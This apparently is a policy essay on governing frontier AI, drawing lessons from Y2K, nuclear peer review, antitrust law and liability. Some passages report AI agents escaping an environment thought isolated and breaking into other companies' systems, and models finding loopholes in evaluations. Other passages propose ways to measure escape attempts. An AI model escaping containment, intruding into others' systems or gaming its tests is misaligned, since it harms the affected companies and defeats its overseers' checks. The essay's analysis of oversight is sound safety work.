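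| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | Limited by business secrecy | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and follow it | State attorney general | The policy and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation |

The public may learn more from the evaluators' reports than from European enforcement, but the Commission has far more power to act on what it finds. A developer that disagrees with METR can release the model anyway and accept the criticism.

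### Why rivals find it hard to slow down

A developer that delays a model loses customers at once, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer industry. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes a similar provision that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without similar safeguards.

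This change is defensible. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes its place, the pause may achieve nothing, and the careful developer loses influence over how the technology develops. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race. Three companies with equally capable models could all continue because none would have a significant lead, even if each would gladly stop alongside the others.

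A joint promise to stop would solve the problem only if nobody could gain by breaking it. If secret training during a pause would earn a developer $1 billion, and getting caught would cost it $4 billion in fines and lost business, it would have a financial reason to cheat unless the chance of detection was above 25%. An evaluator who can see training records and computer use is much more likely than a rival company to detect a secret run. Embedded evaluators can therefore help verify a pause as well as judge whether individual models are safe.

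Uncertainty about the danger makes a joint pause even harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, their contributions collapsed, even though they preferred to cooperate. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specific emergencies. Each would state what would make it act and what it would do, and might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. A developer could then see whether its rivals had promised to pause under the same conditions.

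American companies also worry about competitors abroad. A letter in July 2026 called for an international effort to pace AI development. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding rules are unlikely without a crisis. In their view, the US government prefers to shield its industry, and the Chinese government cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. They advise governments to draft agreements in advance, and companies to expand trusted ways of sharing information with governments. This preparation is useful even if a crisis never comes, but they acknowledge that crises have not reliably led to good rules.

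### Antitrust law

An agreement between rivals to slow down AI development could break antitrust law, because American courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the large carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

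Good intentions would give AI companies little legal protection. They could probably agree on how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since each company would still decide what to build and when to release it. An agreement not to train a larger model before 2028 would be much riskier, even if the companies sincerely feared the result.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly keeps to the first kind of cooperation. Under an agreement announced in 2025, members share information about weaknesses in advanced models, threats to them, and concerning abilities. For example, a member could warn the others about a new way to defeat safeguards, but discussing future prices or release dates would be harder to defend.

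Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, as industry groups did before 2000. In November 2026, the department announced an AI task force that will coordinate enforcement and develop guidance on evaluating compliance measures. But none of the six tasks quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) mentions agreements between competitors.

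Congress could exempt a joint pause from antitrust law, but copying the narrow 1998 exemption would not be enough. A pause would restrict what companies sell, so Congress would have to permit that explicitly. It would be simpler for the government to impose the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other. Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a law.

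### The nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident. In December 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In the Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj recommends the institute as a model for AI companies, because one developer's accident could similarly damage them all.

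Every few years, the institute sends a team to each plant to watch the staff at work and review how they run it. The team includes experienced people from other companies' plants. The institute rates the plant and keeps the results confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of their peers. The comparison puts pressure on the people who can pay for improvements, while confidentiality avoids alarming the public about every weakness.

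Operators also have financial reasons to care how well their own and other plants are run. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor operators have to contribute to the compensation, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more even if nothing goes wrong.

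The same arrangement could give AI companies a reason to inspect each other. Suppose six developers each had to pay $2 billion after a major accident at any of them. If a review reduced one developer's annual chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%, the other five would each save an average of $20 million a year. Their combined savings of $100 million would be ten times CAISI's annual budget.

The institute could not always persuade plant owners to fix problems. Its peer reviewers repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, but the problems continued. The owner made major changes only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987, having found that operators had been asleep on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

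| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Regular visits that include staff from other operators | Outside evaluators, but no regular review by rivals |
| Shared liability | Operators contribute after a very large accident | No common fund |
| Insurance incentives | Ratings affect the cost of cover | No industry insurer with a comparable rating system |
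| Regulator | Can shut a plant down | The EU can order a withdrawal, but no American safety regulator has a similar power |

AI companies have taken small steps towards peer review. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals review major releases in advance, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA succeeded NASD, which could order brokers to take part in Y2K tests because the SEC backed it. The proposed AI body would need similar backing to be more than another voluntary forum.

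Nuclear operators also risked less by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. In 1979, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a visiting engineer could not use what they learned to win customers away. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods, however, could help OpenAI compete. Independent evaluators are a better choice for work that involves trade secrets, but rival AI firms could still review each other's emergency plans and security practices.

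### Objections to close cooperation

Evaluators may become too friendly with the developers they assess, who control their access and may offer them jobs or buy their firms. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Its refusal is some evidence of independence, but a less principled firm might have softened its findings to attract such an offer. A public fund could pay evaluators, and a regulator could assign them to companies. This would leave fewer opportunities for favours, although the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that public officials can also defer to an industry.

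Large companies might support strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Bhardwaj acknowledges that established firms may use the language of safety to form a cartel or slow competitors. Exempting small companies would help, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. It would be fairer to require audits based on a model's abilities and to subsidise them for small developers. The industry's largest companies should not set the thresholds for audits alone.

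Governments can also misuse their influence. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. According to Tom's Hardware, a federal judge called the move "Orwellian". Collin Burns, who directed CAISI for only four days, had worked at Anthropic, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to the company. A developer in a dispute with the government has reason to worry about handing over a model without safeguards. Congress could reduce this danger by giving CAISI a director whom the president could not easily dismiss, a duty to publish its findings, and permanent legal standing, which it still lacked in May. These protections would also make it harder for the White House to hide a result that embarrassed a friendly company.

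Testing can also delay useful products. If a new model would be worth $50 million a day to its users, a 30-day delay would cost them $1.5 billion. The delay would be justified only if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion accident by at least 1.5 percentage points. Few tests could show such a benefit with any confidence, because nobody knows the probabilities. Evaluators can reduce the delay by working alongside the developer during training. They can then finish most of their tests before the model is ready for release, and the developer needs to delay release only if they find a problem it has not fixed.

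## How AI risk differs from the Y2K problem

Evaluators of AI models have no test as simple as the one Y2K teams used, which was to set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Several writers, including people who ran Y2K programmes, disagree about how much this and other differences matter, in large part because they are not all concerned with the same danger.

### What people have compared with Y2K

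*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, makes the most hopeful comparison. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The post, written by someone who works on programming tools, describes Y2K as a disaster that hard work averted and expresses hope that the world can do the same with advanced AI. It also suggests why Y2K went better than the response to COVID-19. The fault did not mutate, the work had a definite end, and anyone could change a clock to see what would happen if nothing were done. None of these clearly holds for advanced AI, so the post's explanation is also a reason to doubt that the success would repeat.

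Others have compared Y2K with the security flaws that AI models are finding in ordinary software. Security Boulevard's *The Day the Security Music Died* (2026) describes the way Y2K forced organisations to cooperate across industries as encouraging. Dash (2026) is less confident in *Y2K 2.0*. He argues that everyone again has to update their systems at once, but nobody knows which systems have the fault or when the deadline is. In *Every Day is Y2K*, Blessing, who prepared the BBC's systems in the Americas for 2000, expects no deadline at all, because each new model will find more flaws.

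Loeb, a historian, thinks fear of an AI apocalypse distracts from a more ordinary danger. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are building AI into their operations to save money, much as programmers once saved memory by dropping two digits from the year. People who refuse to use AI may still come to depend on it. Loeb quotes Bemer's 1974 remark that "we are at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational".

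Long before current AI, two people who led Y2K work had doubts about applying its methods elsewhere. Koskinen told Lee in *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity*, "Cybersecurity will be with us forever." Bruce McConnell, who directed the International Y2K Cooperation Center, said information security was "like Y2K without a fixed date" in CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions*. He thought a clear problem and a firm deadline had made the Y2K work urgent. Both men still believed that partnerships between government and industry would help.

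Bryan's blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (2026) rejects the comparison more completely. Most of his ten differences concern AI that acts for itself, so they are weaker objections to Dash's or Loeb's arguments. It therefore helps to separate flaws that AI exposes in existing infrastructure, failures of AI built into infrastructure, and loss of control over advanced AI.

### What the Y2K methods depended on

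Because Y2K had a fixed date, bank examiners could demand finished tests by June 1999, and Congress could write a disclosure law that expired in 2001. Governments have had to choose their own deadlines for quantum-safe encryption. Canada's deadlines are 2031 for the government's high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest, according to BetaKit's *Need for quantum-safe encryption isn’t new*.

A firm that missed the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000 had a broken system, but a firm that misses an official deadline faces only the penalty the government imposes. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka mevcut şifreleme sistemlerini tehdit ediyor* reports that none of 24 American agencies has finished replacing its encryption, and only one is on course to meet its 2030 target. Official deadlines can still help if someone enforces them. Emergency monitoring also becomes more expensive when it has to run all year. The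 Information Coordination Center collected regular reports for 11 days over the new year, and a year-round version would run about 33 times as long.

The Council's surveys were possible because people agreed on what the Y2K error was, though they disagreed about how common it was, especially in embedded chips. An industry could report that it was 40% finished because its members broadly agreed on what "finished" meant. Bill Briggs, technology chief of the consultancy Deloitte, recalls in IT Brew's *Why Deloitte recommends updating encryption like it's 1999* (2025) that board members could understand the problem without much ambiguity.

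The disagreement over advanced AI is more fundamental. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) contrasts a paper that treats AI as a normal technology, like electricity, with a scenario in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years. Supporters of these two views would struggle to agree on what "40% ready" means. Developers could still report narrower facts in a survey, such as how many of their agents had left a test environment without permission.

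Late starters benefited from guides and automated tools because programmers already knew how to repair a date. In ITPro's *The facts of the Y2K bug*, Coppola, who helped design risk management systems in that period, contrasts the Y2K repairs with the computer work for Hong Kong's return to China, which took nine months instead of the three managers expected. Many software flaws also have known repairs, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Not all mitigations are created equal* points out that defenders already struggle to install them. There is no agreed repair for a model that works against its developer, so shared guides can spread only partial measures such as better monitoring.

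Y2K teams could also test whether a repair had worked. By 1997, according to the LessWrong post, most audit firms had warned clients that auditors could approve their accounts only if their systems were certified. An AI model, however, can behave well in many tests and then badly in the next. Uuk's *mida Eesti peaks tegema, et TI-innovatsioon päriselt õnnestuks* summarises a warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, that models are getting better at finding loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous abilities.

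Joint tests like the brokers' would therefore give less assurance about AI. The electricity drills should be more useful for AI, because participants began by assuming that something had failed. A bank could switch off its AI systems for a day to see whether its staff can still process payments, without knowing what fault might make this necessary.

The date error involved no attacker, so the chemical industry could safely publish a list of the equipment at risk. A list of hospitals with unpatched servers, however, would help criminals choose targets. Embargoes can replace only some of this open disclosure. The Council's practice of publishing totals for each industry is safer to copy, because an attacker learns little from reading that 80% of hospitals have finished patching.

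Once memory was cheap, hardly anyone profited from keeping two-digit years, and some suppliers profited from the repairs. Koskinen could therefore rely on persuasion to "energize people's own self-interest". Bryan notes that, by contrast, millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful and autonomous. The autonomy that lets an agent finish a long task without supervision also lets it do more damage when it goes wrong. Limiting that autonomy makes the product less useful, so a regulator who asks a company to do so will probably need fines or liability as well as persuasion.

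Once a firm had repaired the dates in a system for Y2K, they stayed repaired, so it could cross the system off its inventory and avoid changing it before January 2000. An inventory of AI systems is still worth making, but certifying one model gives little assurance about its replacement. The list of software flaws also keeps growing. If maintainers repair 10 flaws a month and AI tools find 15, the backlog grows by 60 a year. But Blessing may be too pessimistic in expecting this to continue forever, because old code contains a limited number of flaws and programmers can use the same tools to check new code before they release it.

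### From software flaws to loss of control

The table shows how far each AI risk shares the features that made Y2K manageable.

| Feature of Y2K | Flaws that AI exposes | Failures of built-in AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Only official deadlines | No | No |
| Agreed diagnosis | Usually, once someone finds the flaw | Partly | No |
| Known repair | Usually | Often only a fallback | No |
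| Test that shows success | Often, for one flaw | Partly | No |
| No adversary | No | Sometimes | The model itself could be one |
| No profit from the fault | Mostly | No | No |
| Fault stays the same | Each flaw does, but the list grows | No | No |

Flaws in existing infrastructure are the risk most similar to Y2K, because organizations again have to find affected systems, repair them and check on their partners. TRT Haber reports that the American bank JPMorgan has invested heavily in new encryption but warns that it may not finish in time and that its connections to other systems could put it at risk.

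The cost also looks manageable. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that replacing encryption will cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. A bank that spends $1 billion a year on IT would pay $25 million to $50 million in total. The replacement could still take a long time. A cryptographer at NIST told the newspaper that past changes of encryption had taken 10 to 15 years. *Big Tech's encryption alarm spurs reset calls amid rising AI security risks* (Das, 2026) reports that an executive at India's Kotak Mahindra Bank expects companies will have to throw away a lot of hardware.

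The inventories and backup plans used for Y2K remain useful when AI is built into infrastructure. A power company can list where AI makes decisions, which supplier's model it uses, and how staff would manage without it. But the company adopted AI to avoid paying for the older way of working. Suppose an AI control system saves it $20 million a year but has a 10% annual chance of causing $500 million of damage, of which the company would bear $100 million. The company's expected loss is $10 million a year, less than it saves, so it keeps the system even though the expected damage to everyone is $50 million a year. Better information about the risk would not change its decision, but making it pay for enough of the damage would.

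Loss of control would mean that an AI system acted in ways nobody could stop or correct. Uuk writes that, according to the February 2026 safety report, current systems were not capable of this. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, but OpenAI could still shut them down. AI systems had come closer to loss of control, but the incident did not disprove the report's judgement.

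Koskinen told Lee that in Y2K "everybody had an interest in everybody else's success", which describes an assurance problem. AI developers compete, so they may face a free-rider problem instead.

Suppose two developers can each complete their safety work or hurry. If only one hurries, it takes $3 billion of business from the other. If either hurries, an accident becomes more likely, and each developer expects to lose the same amount from it. The table shows one developer's result, in billions of dollars, for two sizes of that expected loss.

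| | Expected loss of 2 | Expected loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0 | 0 |
| It hurries, the rival is careful | 1 | −2 |
| It is careful, the rival hurries | −5 | −8 |
| Both hurry | −2 | −5 |

If the expected loss is $2 billion, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so they face a free-rider problem. If it is $5 billion, each prefers to be careful as long as it trusts its rival to be careful too, as in Y2K. The developers' incentives change when the expected loss reaches $3 billion, the value of the business at stake.

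The problem developers face therefore depends on how dangerous they believe the technology is. If one developer expects to lose $2 billion from an accident and the other $5 billion, the first will hurry whatever the other does, and the second will then do better by hurrying too. A working group like Koskinen's could help two worried developers trust each other, but it would not restrain one who doubted the danger. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so it may give little weight to an accident that would harm millions of people.

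### What a quiet outcome proves

Y2K also affects how people react to warnings about AI. PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) lists Y2K among failed predictions of disaster, along with acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Its author stored a single can of green beans for the new year and had no trouble. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* likewise calls AI the latest in a series of panics, and says the earlier ones all proved wrong.

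Early estimates for embedded chips were far too high, but the PJ Media list includes warnings that people acted on. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, companies solved acid rain and ozone depletion with one-time investments over several years.

In the prevention paradox, a warning can look false because it prompted enough work to prevent the harm. Selfridge, in *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, describes Y2K as a real technical risk that came to look like mass overreaction. It is just as easy to credit work with preventing a harm that was never going to happen. Dash and Briggs both attribute the quiet new year to earlier work, but it would also have been quiet if the danger had been imaginary.

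When people have worked to prevent a danger, a quiet outcome is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real and people work to prevent it, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens. If it is not real, it is certain that nothing happens. After a quiet outcome, the observer should still put the chance that the danger was real at about 47%. If nobody had done any work, and a real danger would have passed quietly only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9%. This is why countries that prepared little, such as Italy, matter so much to the argument over Y2K, although repairs by foreign suppliers make their experience harder to interpret.

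### Records to keep before the outcome

Later observers will need forecasts that events could have proved wrong. Bryan complains that AI risk is always "five years away", and a prediction whose date keeps moving can never be proved wrong. A useful forecast would state what is likely to go wrong, by when and how often if nobody acts. Its author should also record what protective work would change the forecast, so that if little goes wrong, observers cannot treat that as proof of whatever they already believed.

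They will also need to know what people found before they repaired it. Chrysler's locked assembly plant shows that one system had a serious fault, but Kraft's figures are more useful because they include both the number of controllers tested and the number that failed. AI developers could keep similar counts of test runs, unauthorised actions and attempts that their safeguards blocked. An independent archive should hold copies, because a company might delete records that embarrass it. The archive could keep them confidential for several years to protect trade secrets and systems that still need repair.

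Engineers can also keep an unrepaired program, or an AI model without its safeguards, and run it beside the protected version on isolated machines. If the unprotected model tried to break out in 30 of 1,000 runs and the protected one in only 1, the safeguards would very likely have made a difference, even if no accident happened outside the laboratory. Such a test is risky because the isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment the company had believed was isolated.

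The encryption warning may be the easiest to check later. OpenAI and Anthropic could write down the withheld weaknesses now and publish only a fingerprint of the document, made with a hash function. Once most organisations had replaced their encryption, the companies could release the document, and anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that it had not changed. Cryptographers could then test the weaknesses in the old encryption and find out how dangerous they had been.

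No such experiment is possible for loss of control. Records might show that models tried to escape and that safeguards stopped them, but not what the models would have done if they had escaped. A later observer could judge whether the warnings were reasonable given the evidence available at the time, but might never learn whether they were true.
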